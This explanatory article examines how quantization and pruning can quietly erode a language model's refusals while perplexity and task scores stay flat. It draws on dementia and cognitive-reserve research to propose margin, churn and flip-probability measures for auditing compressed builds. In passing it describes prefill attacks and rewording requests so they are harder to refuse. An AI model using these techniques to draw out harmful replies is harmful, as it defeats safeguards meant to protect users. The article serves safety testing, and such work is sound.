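# Hidden loss of safety behaviour in compressed AI models, and what cognitive reserve research suggests for testing them

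## What compression does to a model and how the result is usually checked

A large language model is a neural network that generates text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. It stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers by which it multiplies its inputs at each layer. Even a small model has several billion weights, and developers usually release each one as a 16-bit number. According to *Large Language Model Deployment on Resource-Constrained Edge Devices* (Maliakkal, Makin and colleagues, 2026), a model with 7 billion weights needs about 13 GB of memory at that precision. At 8 bits per weight it needs about 7 GB, and at 4 bits about 4 GB, which fits on a phone. Data centre operators also have reason to shrink models, because memory is expensive.

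Model compression is the general name for techniques that shrink a model. The full-precision model is the original, and a build is one compressed copy of it, made with one method and one setting. Compression disturbs everything the weights do, including the safety behaviour that developers train into chat models, such as declining to help with a crime. Most checks on a build measure its general quality, so it might lose some of its safety behaviour unnoticed. Similarly, a brain can carry heavy damage without symptoms, which neurologists explain by cognitive reserve.

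### Rounding the weights

The commonest form of compression is quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits by rounding it to one of a few allowed values. The simplest version is round-to-nearest. Lin, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *AWQ*, write it as follows, where N is the number of bits:

Δ = max|W| / 2^(N−1)

Q(W) = Δ · Round(W / Δ)

The procedure works on small groups of weights and gives each group its own scale Δ, which is the gap between neighbouring allowed values. Four bits can encode sixteen integers, normally −8 to 7, so each group has sixteen allowed values, from −8Δ to 7Δ.

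In an invented group of eight weights, the one with the largest absolute value is −0.80. The scale is 0.80 / 8 = 0.10. The file stores each weight divided by the scale and rounded to an integer. The build multiplies that integer by the scale to get the value it uses in its computations.

| | | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weight W | −0.80 | 0.33 | 0.07 | −0.24 | 0.52 | 0.02 | −0.41 | 0.66 |
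| W / Δ | −8.0 | 3.3 | 0.7 | −2.4 | 5.2 | 0.2 | −4.1 | 6.6 |
| Stored integer | −8 | 3 | 1 | −2 | 5 | 0 | −4 | 7 |
| Rounded weight Q(W) | −0.80 | 0.30 | 0.10 | −0.20 | 0.50 | 0.00 | −0.40 | 0.70 |
| Error E = Q(W) − W | 0.00 | −0.03 | +0.03 | +0.04 | −0.02 | −0.02 | +0.01 | +0.04 |

The bottom row is the rounding error E. It stays within half a step, here 0.05, unless a weight lies beyond the end of the range. A weight of 0.79 would need the integer 8, which is not in this set, so it would become 0.70.

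For an input x, the original computes Wx and the build computes Q(W)x, which equals Wx + Ex. Each layer therefore passes a slightly wrong result to the next, and the size of the error depends on the input as well as on E. The same rounding can barely change the output for one prompt but change it much more for another.

A single large weight can make rounding coarser for its whole group. If the first weight in the example were −3.20, the scale would rise to 0.40. Then 0.33 and 0.52 would both become 0.40, and 0.07 and 0.02 would both become zero. Small groups limit this damage but require storing more scales.

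Removing even a few bits makes rounding errors much larger. *Which Quantization Should I Use?* (Kurt, 2026) gives the standard approximation, in which errors spread evenly over a step of width Δ have a variance of Δ²/12. Removing one bit roughly doubles the step and so roughly quadruples the variance. Going from 8 bits to 4 makes the step about sixteen times as wide.

### GPTQ, AWQ and the GGUF formats

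Plain rounding treats every weight alike. GPTQ and AWQ improve on it by first running a small sample of text, called calibration data, through the original model.

*GPTQ* (Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that aims to preserve each layer's output on the calibration data. The method rounds a layer's weights column by column, and after each column it adjusts the remaining weights to cancel as much of the rounding error as possible. Some weights end up further from their original values than plain rounding would put them, but the layer's output stays closer to the original. The method compressed models with 175 billion weights to 3 or 4 bits per weight in about four hours on a single graphics processor.

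AWQ relies on the observation that between 0.1% and 1% of a model's weights matter far more than the rest. Lin and colleagues found that activations, the numbers that flow through the network as it processes text, identify these weights much better than weight size, which is a poor guide. AWQ multiplies the important weights by a factor before rounding and divides the matching inputs by the same factor. This keeps the product the same but shrinks the rounding error relative to the size of those weights. In a 3-bit test on OPT-6.7B, an older open model, doubling the most important 1% of weights before rounding cut perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 23.54 to 11.92. The original model's perplexity was 10.86.

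GGUF is the file format of llama.cpp, an open-source program that runs language models on ordinary computers. Its quantization formats differ largely in how they store the scales. In the older formats, such as Q8_0 and Q4_0, each block of 32 weights has one scale. The newer "k-quants", from Q6_K down to Q2_K, divide a super-block of 256 weights into smaller groups and compress the groups' scales as well. The digit in the name is the nominal number of bits per weight, and a final S, M or L marks a small, medium or large variant.

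These names only roughly describe a file's contents. For Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model with 8 billion weights, llama.cpp's *quantize* guide lists 4.89 bits per weight for Q4_K_M and 3.16 for Q2_K. These figures are higher than the 4 and 2 in the names because scales take up space and some parts of the model stay at higher precision. Two files with the same label can also behave differently, because the program can use calibration data to choose which weights to protect. On the earlier Llama 3 8B, this step lowered the perplexity of a Q2_K build from 9.75 to about 8.65, according to llama.cpp's *Perplexity* guide. A test result for one Q2_K file may therefore not hold for another Q2_K file of the same model.

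### Pruning and distillation

Pruning sets weights to zero or removes whole parts of a network. Unstructured pruning sets the individual weights that seem to matter least to zero. These zeros are scattered through the weight matrices, so ordinary hardware gains little speed from them. Structured pruning removes entire neurons, channels or layers, which leaves a smaller network that runs faster on standard chips.

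Distillation trains a smaller model, the student, on the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. Those outputs can be finished text or the probabilities that the teacher assigns to every possible next token, which carry more information. Developers often combine distillation with pruning. *UniComp* (2026), a comparison of compression methods, describes the usual sequence, in which developers prune the original model to obtain a compact student, then train that student with the original as its teacher.

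Anyone who has the original model can compute E for a quantized build weight by weight. A student trained from scratch has no weights that correspond to the teacher's, so testers can compare only the two models' behaviour and internal activations.

### Training and measuring refusal

A language model first learns to continue text by training on a very large collection of documents. The resulting base model has had no specific training in how to treat harmful requests. Developers then train it further on example conversations and on judgements about which of two replies is better. This later stage includes harmful requests paired with refusals, and most refusal behaviour seems to come from it. In the medical safety tests in *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026), base models refused 10% to 31% of harmful requests, and models with the later training refused 37% to 75%.

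The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that a model declines. Researchers measure it by sending the model a fixed list of such requests and labelling each reply. The attack success rate is the share of requests that draw a harmful reply. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) uses it for Do-Not-Answer, a list of 939 instructions that a model should refuse. The two rates need not add up to 100%, because some replies are neither refusals nor harmful. For example, a model badly damaged by compression may answer a request for bomb-making instructions with gibberish. A fall in the refusal rate can therefore overstate the rise in harmful replies.

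A model that refused every request would have a perfect refusal rate but be useless. Over-refusal, or refusing harmless requests, therefore needs a separate test, using questions that only sound alarming, such as how to kill a frozen process on a computer. Compression could also increase over-refusal.

Some tests also use a prefill, in which the tester writes the first words of the model's reply, such as "Sure, here is how", and checks whether the model goes on to comply or refuses. A model chooses each token based on all the tokens before it, so a compliant opening makes a compliant continuation more likely. A prefill therefore tests whether a refusal depends on the first few words of the reply.

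Thousands of replies are too many for people to read, so researchers usually label them with software. The crudest method searches for stock phrases such as "I can't help with that". Other methods use a trained classifier or a second language model as judge. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, used Google's Gemma 3 12B as the main judge and had Claude Sonnet 4 label 11,470 of the same items again. The two agreed on 89.9% of them, with a kappa of 0.873 (a measure that corrects for chance agreement, where 1 is perfect). That is good agreement, but they still disagreed on about one label in ten, so a change of a point or two in a refusal rate means little if different judges scored the original and the compressed build. Kadadekar also flags any build for which phrase-matching and the judge differ by 20 points or more. This can happen when replies open with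 an apology and then give the instructions anyway.

### Churn and net shift

Comparing the refusal rates of the original and compressed models can hide most of what has changed. Suppose a tester sends the same 200 harmful requests to both models, and the original refuses 160. The compressed model answers 12 of those 160, but refuses 12 others that the original answered. Both models have a refusal rate of 80%, even though they differ on 24 requests.

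The net shift is the change in the rate after flips in opposite directions cancel, and here it is zero. Churn is the share of items on which the build's decision differs from the original's in either direction, here 24 out of 200, or 12%. With *a* refusals lost, *b* refusals gained and *n* items:

net shift = (b − a) / n

churn = (a + b) / n

The direction of each flip also matters for safety. The compressed model now answers twelve dangerous requests that the original refused, and its twelve new refusals don't make those answers less dangerous.

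Cancellation on this scale is common in ordinary benchmarks. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) introduced the word "flips" for answers that change between the original model and the compressed build, and reported flips of 5% or more where accuracy changed by 2% or less. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, collected 1,707 published comparisons of a quantized model with its original, each on a single task. Median churn, the share of answers that switched between right and wrong, was 12.0%, while the median net change in accuracy was 2.2 points. The two scores were identical in 145 comparisons, but in 128 of those the build got different questions right. Most of the comparisons involve volunteers' conversions of models from 2023. For the newer builds from a professional vendor, both figures were a little over a third as large, but churn was still about five times the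 net change.

### The quality-only shortcut

In the usual sequence, a model's developer tests its safety at full precision and publishes the results. Someone else, often a different company or a volunteer, then makes a compressed build and checks that its general quality has survived. If it has, users treat the original's safety results as applying to the build. Kadadekar describes pipelines that screen for quality first and test safety "only later, if at all". Duan (2026) notes in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* that people typically accept a quantized model when its perplexity or task accuracy stays near the original's.

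To compute perplexity, a program runs a fixed text through the model, takes the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave each actual next token, and raises *e* to that power. A perplexity of 7 means the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among seven equally likely tokens. Contributors to llama.cpp conventionally use the test portion of WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, as the text. Task accuracy is the share of correct answers on a benchmark.

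The results of these checks are reassuring for Llama 3.1 8B. In the table below, the bits and file sizes come from llama.cpp, and the scores come from Kurt, who tested the chat version of the model. The task score is the mean over five benchmarks, which cover mathematics, common sense, instruction-following, general knowledge and truthfulness.

| Format | Bits per weight | Size (GiB) | Perplexity | Mean task score |
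|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (16-bit) | 16.00 | 14.96 | 7.32 | 69.47 |
| Q8_0 | 8.50 | 7.95 | 7.33 | 69.41 |
| Q6_K | 6.56 | 6.14 | 7.35 | 69.23 |
| Q5_K_M | 5.70 | 5.33 | 7.40 | 69.36 |
| Q4_K_M | 4.89 | 4.58 | 7.56 | 69.15 |
| Q3_K_S | 3.64 | 3.41 | 8.96 | 65.49 |
| Q2_K | 3.16 | 2.95 | not tested | not tested |

Q4_K_M takes up less than a third of the space and scores a third of a point lower. Many people would release it on those numbers, although none of the five benchmarks measures whether the model refuses harmful requests. Kurt acknowledges that perplexity does not fully capture safety-relevant behaviour either.

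The shortcut is somewhat reasonable because the same E affects everything a build does. If the build's predictions over a long text barely change, one might expect its refusals to hold too. Perplexity is also easier to measure, since it takes one pass over a fixed text, whereas a safety test needs generated replies and a judge to label them.

But Wikipedia articles contain hardly any requests that a model should refuse, so average perplexity over them can stay flat even when refusals change. Perplexity is also a poor measure of what fine-tuning adds, and refusal comes largely from fine-tuning. The llama.cpp guide warns that fine-tuned models typically have higher perplexity than their base models, even though people prefer their replies. A small average change can also hide many individual ones. A Q4_K_M build of Llama 3 8B raised perplexity by under 3%, but its most likely next token differed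 from the original's at 8% of positions. Kadadekar tested directly whether quality scores can stand in for refusal tests and found builds that passed on quality even though their refusal rates had fallen.

Published claims that a compressed build matches its original rarely include enough information for readers to check even the part about quality. Singh audited 16 such claims from method papers, model cards and vendors' documentation. None came with a threshold, set in advance, for what would count as a negligible difference, or with item-by-item results for the tasks it was based on. Ten had no number attached, only words such as "negligible". Singh does not call any of the claims false, and several are probably true, but readers cannot work out the churn behind them.

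Can a compressed model's safety behaviour gradually weaken while its perplexity and task scores barely change? If so, would that behaviour then fail suddenly after a little more compression or on a slightly harder request?

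## How brain damage can stay hidden: the research on cognitive reserve

The idea that brain damage can build up while a person still performs normally comes from research on dementia, a loss of memory and thinking severe enough to disrupt daily life. Its most common cause is Alzheimer's disease, in which two proteins collect in the brain. Amyloid forms clumps called plaques between nerve cells (neurons), and tau forms tangles inside them. According to *Is intracranial volume a suitable proxy for brain reserve?*, both proteins accumulate for decades before thinking declines.

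Katzman, Terry and colleagues (1988), in *Clinical, pathological, and neurochemical changes in dementia*, examined the brains of 137 nursing home residents after death. The residents, whose average age was 85.5, had taken tests of memory, mental state and everyday abilities while alive. Of the whole group, 78% had dementia and 55% had typical Alzheimer's disease.

Ten residents didn't fit the pattern. They had performed in the top fifth of the home, at least as well as the best performers with healthy brains. But their brains had the features of mild Alzheimer's disease, with 80% as many plaques as the brains of residents with Alzheimer's dementia. Their brains were also heavier than those of healthy residents of the same age and contained more large neurons.

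Katzman and colleagues offered two explanations. The ten might have been in the early stages of Alzheimer's disease but escaped the usual loss of large neurons. Or they might have started life with larger brains and more neurons, and so had "a greater reserve". It's hard to tell from an autopsy which explanation is right, because a neuron count at death doesn't show how many the person had at 40.

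Ten people is a small group, but later studies have repeatedly found the same mismatch. *Education and Dementia in the Context of the Cognitive Reserve Hypothesis* (Meng and D'Arcy, 2012) cites autopsy studies in which 10% to 40% of people with mild to moderate brain damage had shown no symptoms of dementia.

### Cognitive reserve, brain reserve and brain maintenance

Researchers used "reserve" and related words in conflicting ways for years. In 2019 the US National Institute on Aging began funding a group led by Yaakov Stern, a neuropsychologist at Columbia University, to agree on definitions. More than 40 researchers contributed to the result, *Framework for Terms Used in the Research of Reserve and Resilience* (2022), which defines three concepts:

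- Cognitive reserve is a property of the brain that lets a person perform better than expected, given how much ageing, injury or disease has changed it.
- Brain reserve is the physical stock of neurons, synapses and so on that a person has at a given time. Someone with a larger stock can lose more of it before symptoms appear.
- Brain maintenance is the relative absence of damage over time.

Suppose three 80-year-olds all do well on a memory test. The first has suffered little brain damage (brain maintenance). The second has lost a lot of brain tissue but had more to begin with (brain reserve). The third has lost just as much from an average-sized brain, and copes by using the remaining networks more efficiently or by drawing on others (cognitive reserve). The memory test alone doesn't show which explanation applies to whom.

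For this reason, a good score is not evidence of reserve unless the researcher also knows how much damage the person has. One common method, which Simfukwe, An and Youn (2025) describe in *Mechanisms and Impact of Cognitive Reserve in Normal Aging and Alzheimer's Disease*, compares each person's score with the score that their damage predicts:

reserve estimate = observed score − score predicted from damage

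If people with a certain amount of brain shrinkage average 22 out of 30 on a test, a person with that much shrinkage who scores 27 has a reserve estimate of +5. If people with undamaged brains average 28, a person with an undamaged brain who also scores 27 has an estimate of −1.

Researchers also want to know what gives people reserve. The framework says that such a study needs a measure of brain damage, a measure of cognition and a third variable, such as education, that might change the relationship between them. A typical analysis fits an equation like this one:

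score = a + b × damage + c × education + d × (damage × education)

Damage lowers scores, so *b* is negative. If *c* is positive, more educated people score higher at any given level of damage. If *d* is positive, each unit of damage lowers their scores by less, as expected if education acts as a buffer. Under the framework, a positive *c* is weak evidence of cognitive reserve and a positive *d* is stronger evidence. Ideally, researchers follow the same people for years and use changes in damage and cognition instead of a single measurement of each.

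### The threshold model

*Is intracranial volume a suitable proxy for brain reserve?* traces the threshold model of dementia to the psychiatrist Martin Roth. Roth argued that some protective mechanism offsets brain damage until the damage reaches a critical level, after which symptoms are unavoidable.

In a simple version of the model, D is the amount of damage and R is a person's reserve, meaning the damage they can absorb before their function falls. M is the amount of damage at which function is gone, however much reserve the person had. On a scale where full function is 100:

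function = 100, when D is at most R

function = 100 × (M − D) / (M − R), when D is between R and M

Ann and Ben are imagined patients. In both, damage starts at age 60 and grows by 4 units a year, and M is 80. Ann has low reserve (R = 40) and Ben has high reserve (R = 60).

| Age | Damage in both | Ann's function | Ben's function |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 70 | 40 | 100 | 100 |
| 75 | 60 | 50 | 100 |
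| 78 | 72 | 20 | 40 |
| 80 | 80 | 0 | 0 |

Ann starts to decline at 70 and loses 10 points a year. Ben starts at 75 and loses 20 points a year, because his damage will reach M in only five years. Ben is never worse off than Ann at the same age. But a doctor who began seeing each of them when their symptoms started would see Ben get worse twice as fast.

A threshold alone would explain only why Ben's symptoms start later. If each unit of damage beyond R reduced both patients' function by the same amount, Ben would begin to decline five years after Ann and then decline at the same rate. The model predicts a faster decline for Ben only with a further assumption. One option is that both patients share the end point M, which reserve can't postpone. Another is that damage speeds up over time, so that someone who crosses the threshold later is by then accumulating damage faster.

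Some autopsy studies in Meng and D'Arcy's review suggest that reserve runs out as damage becomes severe. In a study of 294 Catholic nuns, dementia diagnoses were 26% less frequent among those with higher education when damage was milder, but only 13% less frequent when it was severe. In a study of 2,051 people, those with more education scored higher on a standard test of mental state when damage was absent or mild, but the gap narrowed when damage was advanced.

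### Education and the risk of dementia

Most studies use years of education as a stand-in for reserve because it is easy to record. Meng and D'Arcy reviewed 133 articles covering 437,477 people and pooled the results of 69. In studies of prevalence, which count how many people have dementia at one time, the odds of dementia were 2.61 times as high for people with little education as for people with more. In studies of incidence, which count new cases over a period, the odds were 1.88 times as high. If 5% of a well-educated group had dementia, odds 2.61 times as high would mean that about 12% of a poorly educated group had it.

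The prevalence figure is probably too high. When Meng and D'Arcy corrected for studies that may have gone unpublished, it fell to 1.87. Results also varied widely between studies, perhaps partly because some defined "low education" as illiteracy and another as up to 16 years of schooling.

The link between education and dementia risk fits the threshold model, but it would also arise without any reserve. Suppose that doctors diagnose dementia when a score falls below 70, and that two people each lose one point a year. The person who starts at 90 will reach 70 ten years later than the person who starts at 80, even though neither has sustained damage without losing points. Kremen, Elman and colleagues (2022), in *Cognitive Reserve and Related Constructs*, describe this pattern of parallel decline from different starting levels, which an earlier researcher named "preserved differentiation". In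 the equation above, *c* would be positive and *d* would be zero.

The threshold model also predicts that more educated patients will fall ill later, but they don't seem to. Of the eight studies of age at onset that Meng and D'Arcy list, five found earlier onset in more educated patients and three found no difference. *Cognitive Reserve as a Predictor of Age of Onset and Cognitive Decline* (Marmor, Vakil and colleagues, 2025) found no significant overall correlation between reserve and age at diagnosis in 642 people with Alzheimer's disease. This evidence against the model is weaker than it looks, because educated people may notice symptoms and see a doctor sooner, and studies that include only patients leave out anyone whose reserve held off symptoms until they died of something else.

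### Decline after symptoms begin

The model's more surprising prediction is that people with high reserve get worse faster once they have symptoms. Gamble, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive reserve and its impact on cognitive and functional abilities*, tested this with data from IDEAL, a British dementia study. They followed 1,537 people with mild to moderate dementia for two years and tested them annually. Their measure of reserve combined education, occupation and leisure activities, and the cognitive test was scored out of 100.

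People with more reserve scored higher at the start but declined faster. Each extra unit of reserve was associated with a starting score 1.43 points higher and an additional loss of 0.37 points a year. At that rate, about half of the initial advantage was gone after two years, though people with high reserve still scored better. According to their carers, they also became dependent on others somewhat faster. However, neither their own nor their carers' ratings of everyday tasks, such as managing money, showed a clear difference in the rate of decline.

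Gamble and colleagues think the people with high reserve declined faster because their disease was more advanced by the time it showed. The same happens to Ben in the model, but the study didn't measure brain damage, so it couldn't test this explanation. Only 851 of the original participants took part in the final round, so the estimates also depend on assumptions about the 45% who had left.

Earlier studies mostly had similar results. Meng and D'Arcy's review lists 20 studies under cognitive decline. In 12 of them, more educated people declined faster on at least some tests. Four found no difference, one found slower decline, and the other three had mixed results or measured something else. Two autopsy studies elsewhere in the review, with 87 and 172 Alzheimer's patients, also found that education made no difference to the rate of decline.

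The effect may also depend on which ability researchers test. *Education Levels and Poststroke Cognitive Trajectories* pooled data on 2,019 stroke survivors and adjusted for their cognitive performance before the stroke. After the stroke, college graduates declined faster than people who had not finished high school in executive function, which covers planning and self-control, but not in memory or overall cognition.

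### How sudden the decline is

The faster decline in these studies is usually still gradual. The average score in IDEAL fell from 68.6 to 64.6 over two years, or about two points a year on the 100-point scale.

Change-point studies estimate when a slow decline speeds up. Clouston, Glymour and Muñiz Terrera (2015), in *Educational inequalities in aging-related declines in fluid cognition*, used test scores from 9,401 Americans aged 55 and over, who had taken the tests roughly every two years for up to 17 years. They fitted a straight line and a line with one bend to each person's scores, and kept the better fit. They took a downward bend as the probable onset of disease.

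On average, the bend, where decline sped up, came 5.6 years before people reported a new diagnosis of dementia. The method is too crude to use on individual patients. It picked out only 44% of the people who went on to report dementia, and wrongly flagged about 11% of those who did not.

Education had a small effect on when the bend came. Each additional year of schooling lowered the risk of reaching it at any given time by about 2%. But letting the rate of decline vary with education, before or after the bend, did not improve the model. A smaller change-point study of 117 people aged 75 to 85, included in Meng and D'Arcy's review, found that more educated people reached the bend later and then declined faster, both of which the threshold model predicts.

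The larger study tested people two years apart, so a collapse over a few months would look much like a decline over two years. Clouston and colleagues also needed at least five rounds of tests from each person, which excluded anyone who became too ill to continue early on. Still, in their results and those from IDEAL, decline speeds up over years. The sharp corner in Ann's and Ben's numbers appears because the formula is simple.

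### Whether education builds reserve

The largest recent study of education and ageing found little sign that schooling protects the brain or helps it tolerate damage. Fjell, Rogeberg and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating the Role of Education in Cognitive Decline and Brain Aging*, analysed 407,356 memory scores from 170,795 people over 50 in 33 countries. They also used 15,157 brain scans from 6,472 people to compare changes in memory with changes in the brain.

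More educated people had better memories at every age, but their memories worsened at nearly the same rate as those of less educated people. In the group with brain scans, memory fell over ten years by 0.20 standard deviations in the more educated half and 0.26 in the less educated half. The condition of the brain regions most closely tied to memory fell by 0.68 and 0.74, respectively. Fjell and colleagues tested the equivalent of *d* and found no significant sign that a given amount of brain decline led to less memory loss in more educated people.

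Much of the link between education and memory may have been there from early life. Among the people studied, those with more education had larger skulls on average, and skull size is largely settled in childhood. Children with larger brains and better memories may be more likely to stay in education.

People with more education also tend to have more money. Williams, Kuhn and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic review of the association between life-course socioeconomic status and late-life cognitive...*, reviewed 18 studies that followed people's social and economic circumstances across their lives. In one, education did not protect against dementia, but having very little wealth strongly predicted it. Researchers who record only education could therefore mistake the effects of wealth for those of reserve.

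These results don't settle whether people with high reserve decline faster once they are ill. The people in Fjell and colleagues' brain scan analysis had no cognitive impairment, and the threshold model predicts faster decline only after symptoms begin. Education could make no difference to the rate of decline in healthy people and still be associated with faster decline in patients. However, the scans count against a strict threshold. If damage had no effect until it reached R, healthy people's brains could shrink without any change in memory, but in this study brain volume and memory declined together. The researchers had chosen brain regions where this was true, so the finding doesn't rule out silent damage elsewhere.

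Other studies of the rate of decline disagree. In *Education Does Not Affect Cognitive Decline in Aging*, Berggren, Nilsson and Lövdén (2018) found evidence from a long-running Swedish study that education did not affect the rate of decline in memory, general knowledge or spatial ability. By contrast, *Influence of Cognitive Reserve on Cognitive Trajectories* reported slower decline in people with the most reserve, even after the researchers adjusted for the damage found in 648 autopsies.

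### Measuring the wrong damage

Any estimate of reserve is only as good as the measure of damage it is based on. Paap (2024), in *Cognitive Reserve?*, points out that the brain's physical state determines how well a person can think, so nobody can outperform their brain. A person does "better than expected" only because the researcher's prediction left something out. For example, researchers might predict scores from brain volume alone, then discover that good connections between regions explain why some people beat the prediction. Once the researchers add connections to the model, those people perform as expected and no longer appear to have reserve.

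This may have happened with plaques. *Clinico-pathologic studies in dementia* (1988) found numerous plaques in the brains of six out of nine very old people who didn't have dementia. Plaque counts were poor at distinguishing people with dementia from people without it. Tangle counts were much better, as everyone with numerous tangles in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, had dementia. A person with many plaques and few tangles might seem to have great reserve when they have little of the damage that matters most. Similarly, a study of 130 older Catholic clergy, included in Meng and D'Arcy's review, found that education changed the relationship between plaques and cognition, but not between tangles and cognition.

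Researchers can now estimate the biological stage of a living patient's Alzheimer's disease from scans and fluid samples, which gives them more than one measure of damage to compare with symptoms.

### Tests with a ceiling

Damage can also seem to have no effect because the test is too easy. Imagine a woman who could score 40 on a memory test if it had enough hard questions, but the test stops at 30. She loses two points of ability a year. For the first five years she gets full marks, and then her score drops to 28, 26 and 24. Her results look as if she was protected until she crossed a threshold, even though she lost ability at the same rate throughout.

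A test's ceiling can also make decline seem to start later than it did. A man who started at 50 points and lost two a year would get full marks for ten years. If he also had more education than the woman, researchers might credit his schooling with five extra years of protection. But a ceiling would not make his score fall faster than hers afterwards, so the studies that found faster decline in patients are harder to explain by a ceiling.

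A diagnosis is an especially coarse test because it has only two results. In *Clinico-pathologic studies in dementia*, five of the six people with numerous plaques but no dementia had declined on yearly tests of memory and thinking. Their impairment was too mild to count as dementia, so anyone who looked only at their diagnoses would have concluded that the damage had had no effect.

The ten residents in Katzman and colleagues' study are harder to dismiss as evidence, because they were among the best performers in the home. But comparing them with other residents doesn't rule out decline. If they had been exceptionally able when young, they could have declined a lot and still scored near the top.

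Following people over time avoids that problem but introduces another, because people get better at a test by taking it. In Fjell and colleagues' data, practice multiplied the odds of remembering a word by 1.5 at the first repeat of the test and by 2.5 at the fifth. Ageing lowered the odds by about 4% a year, so the practice from a single earlier test could offset roughly ten years of decline. Fjell and colleagues corrected for practice, but a clinic that only compared a patient's raw scores might see no change.

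A harder test can reveal losses that an easy one misses. Cognitive stress tests such as the LASSI-L, a deliberately demanding test of memory for word lists, are based on this idea. If a person with known brain damage does as well as healthy people on a test where almost nobody gets full marks, a ceiling effect can't explain the result.

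## Damage, reserve and threshold defined for a compressed model

Two groups of researchers have already damaged versions of GPT-2, an early family of language models from OpenAI, to look for something like reserve. *Multitasking Models are Robust to Structural Failure* starts from the finding that symptoms of dementia appear later in bilingual speakers than in people with similar brain damage who speak one language. The researchers deleted neurons at random, pruned small weights and added noise to weights. Bilingual versions of GPT-2 kept more of their performance than monolingual versions under all three kinds of damage.

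In *Too Big to Fail*, Li, Sheng and colleagues (2024) switched off attention heads, the parts of a network that relate each token to the others. In larger GPT-2 models, they had to switch off a disproportionately larger share of the heads to cause a similar loss. They suggest that the attention mechanism may have analogues of both brain reserve and cognitive reserve.

Neither group measured refusals or any other safety behaviour. They also used overall performance, which doesn't show how close a particular decision is to changing. An auditor looking for a hidden loss of refusals needs definitions that apply to individual decisions.

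### Four quantities an auditor can measure

| Term | In a person | In a compressed model |
|---|---|---|
| Damage | Tangles, plaques, lost tissue | Error in the weights, or the resulting change in likelihood |
| Performance | Score on a test of thinking | A decision, such as refusing a request |
| Reserve | Damage the person can absorb before symptoms | The margin behind the decision |
| Threshold | Amount of damage at which symptoms begin | A margin of zero, where the decision changes |

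The most direct measure of damage is the size of the rounding error E relative to the size of the weights W. For the eight invented weights in the earlier example, the square root of the sum of squares is 0.077 for the errors and 1.298 for the weights, so the damage is about 6%.

The change in likelihood, measured as the rise in the natural logarithm of perplexity, shows how much of this error reaches the output. For the Q4_K_M build of Llama 3.1 8B, perplexity rose from 7.32 to 7.56, so the change is ln(7.56) − ln(7.32), or 0.032 per token.

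The margin measures how strongly a model prefers its chosen decision to the alternative. For refusal, a simple version compares two ways of opening a reply:

m = ln P(refusing opening) − ln P(complying opening)

If the program always picks the more likely opening, the model refuses when the margin m is positive and complies when it is negative. For one request, the model might give the refusing opening a probability of 95% and the complying one 5%, so the margin is ln(0.95 / 0.05), or about 3. For another, the probabilities might be 62% and 38%, so the margin is about 0.5. The model refuses both requests, so both count the same towards its refusal rate, but a much smaller disturbance would change the second decision.

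This margin covers only the opening of the reply, so an auditor still has to label full replies.

### Where the analogy is weak

Brain damage builds up over decades, whereas compression happens once. The 4-bit and 3-bit builds are each made directly from the original model, and rounding to a coarser set of values gives a different pattern of errors. A series of builds at 8, 4 and 3 bits is therefore more like several patients with different amounts of damage than one patient followed over time.

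People with cognitive reserve may cope with damage by using other brain networks, but a compressed model doesn't reorganise itself, because its weights stay fixed unless someone trains it again. The nearest equivalent is GPTQ, which adjusts the remaining weights as it rounds, but this happens before release and relies on calibration text that may contain no harmful requests. The margin is therefore closer to brain reserve, a stock that damage uses up, than to cognitive reserve.

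In the threshold model of dementia, each person has a single reserve R. A language model has a separate margin for every prompt, so some of its refusals can fail while others remain secure, and there is no single point at which symptoms begin.

An auditor who has the original model can run it and the compressed build on the same prompt and measure exactly how far the margin moved. In this respect the auditor's job is easier than that of a neurologist, who has to estimate a patient's reserve from what is typical at a given level of damage.

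### The probability that a decision flips

Compression can't change a decision if it moves the decision's margin by less than the margin itself. *Do We Need the Largest LLMs for Every Clinical Decision?* (2026) calculates the largest change that rounding errors could cause as they pass through the network, in order to guarantee that a decision will stay the same. The bound was far too loose to be useful, so it is more practical to estimate the probability that a decision will change.

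Let m be the original's margin and m′ the build's. The noise model treats the difference as a random error ε, which follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ and doesn't depend on m:

m′ = m + ε

When the original refuses, m is positive, and the decision flips if ε falls below −m. Dividing by σ turns ε into a standard normal variable, so the probability is Φ(−m/σ), where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. When the original complies, m is negative and the decision flips if ε exceeds |m|. The normal distribution is symmetric, so the formula is the same in both cases:

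P(flip) = Φ(−|m| / σ)

The normal distribution is a reasonable first guess because the error in a margin is the sum of many small rounding errors. An auditor can measure σ by running the original and the build on the same prompts and taking the standard deviation of the differences between their margins. This standard deviation also measures damage, in the same units as the reserve.

Suppose that a build has σ = 1 and that the original refuses a set of plainly worded requests with a margin of 3. The chance of a flip is Φ(−3), so the build answers about 0.1% of the requests. Someone then rewords them to make them harder to refuse, which cuts the margin to 0.5. The original still refuses them all, but the chance of a flip is now Φ(−0.5), so the build answers about 31%. The build is no more damaged than before, and a test that used only the plain wording would have found almost nothing wrong.

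The table below gives the probability of a flip at each margin as σ doubles. Removing one bit roughly doubles the rounding step, so if σ grows in proportion to the step, each column could represent one bit fewer than the one before.

| | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 | σ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin 3 | almost 0% | 0.1% | 6.7% | 22.7% |
| Margin 0.5 | 15.9% | 30.9% | 40.1% | 45.0% |

The top row looks like the threshold model with its corner rounded off. Nothing visible happens at first, and then losses mount quickly. The overall refusal rate falls more suddenly when the margins vary less. If most refusals have margins close to 3, they start to fail at about the same level of damage. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) applies this noise model to refusal and argues that margins vary little when a single layer determines safety. But that paper is about rounding the intermediate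 results a model stores while it processes text, not rounding its weights.

Noise that pushes equally in both directions can still lower a refusal rate. Suppose 200 requests all lie 0.5 from the threshold, and the original model refuses 160 and answers 40. With σ = 1, the compressed build loses about 49 refusals and gains about 12. Its refusal rate drops from 80% to about 62% because the original refused more of these requests than it answered.

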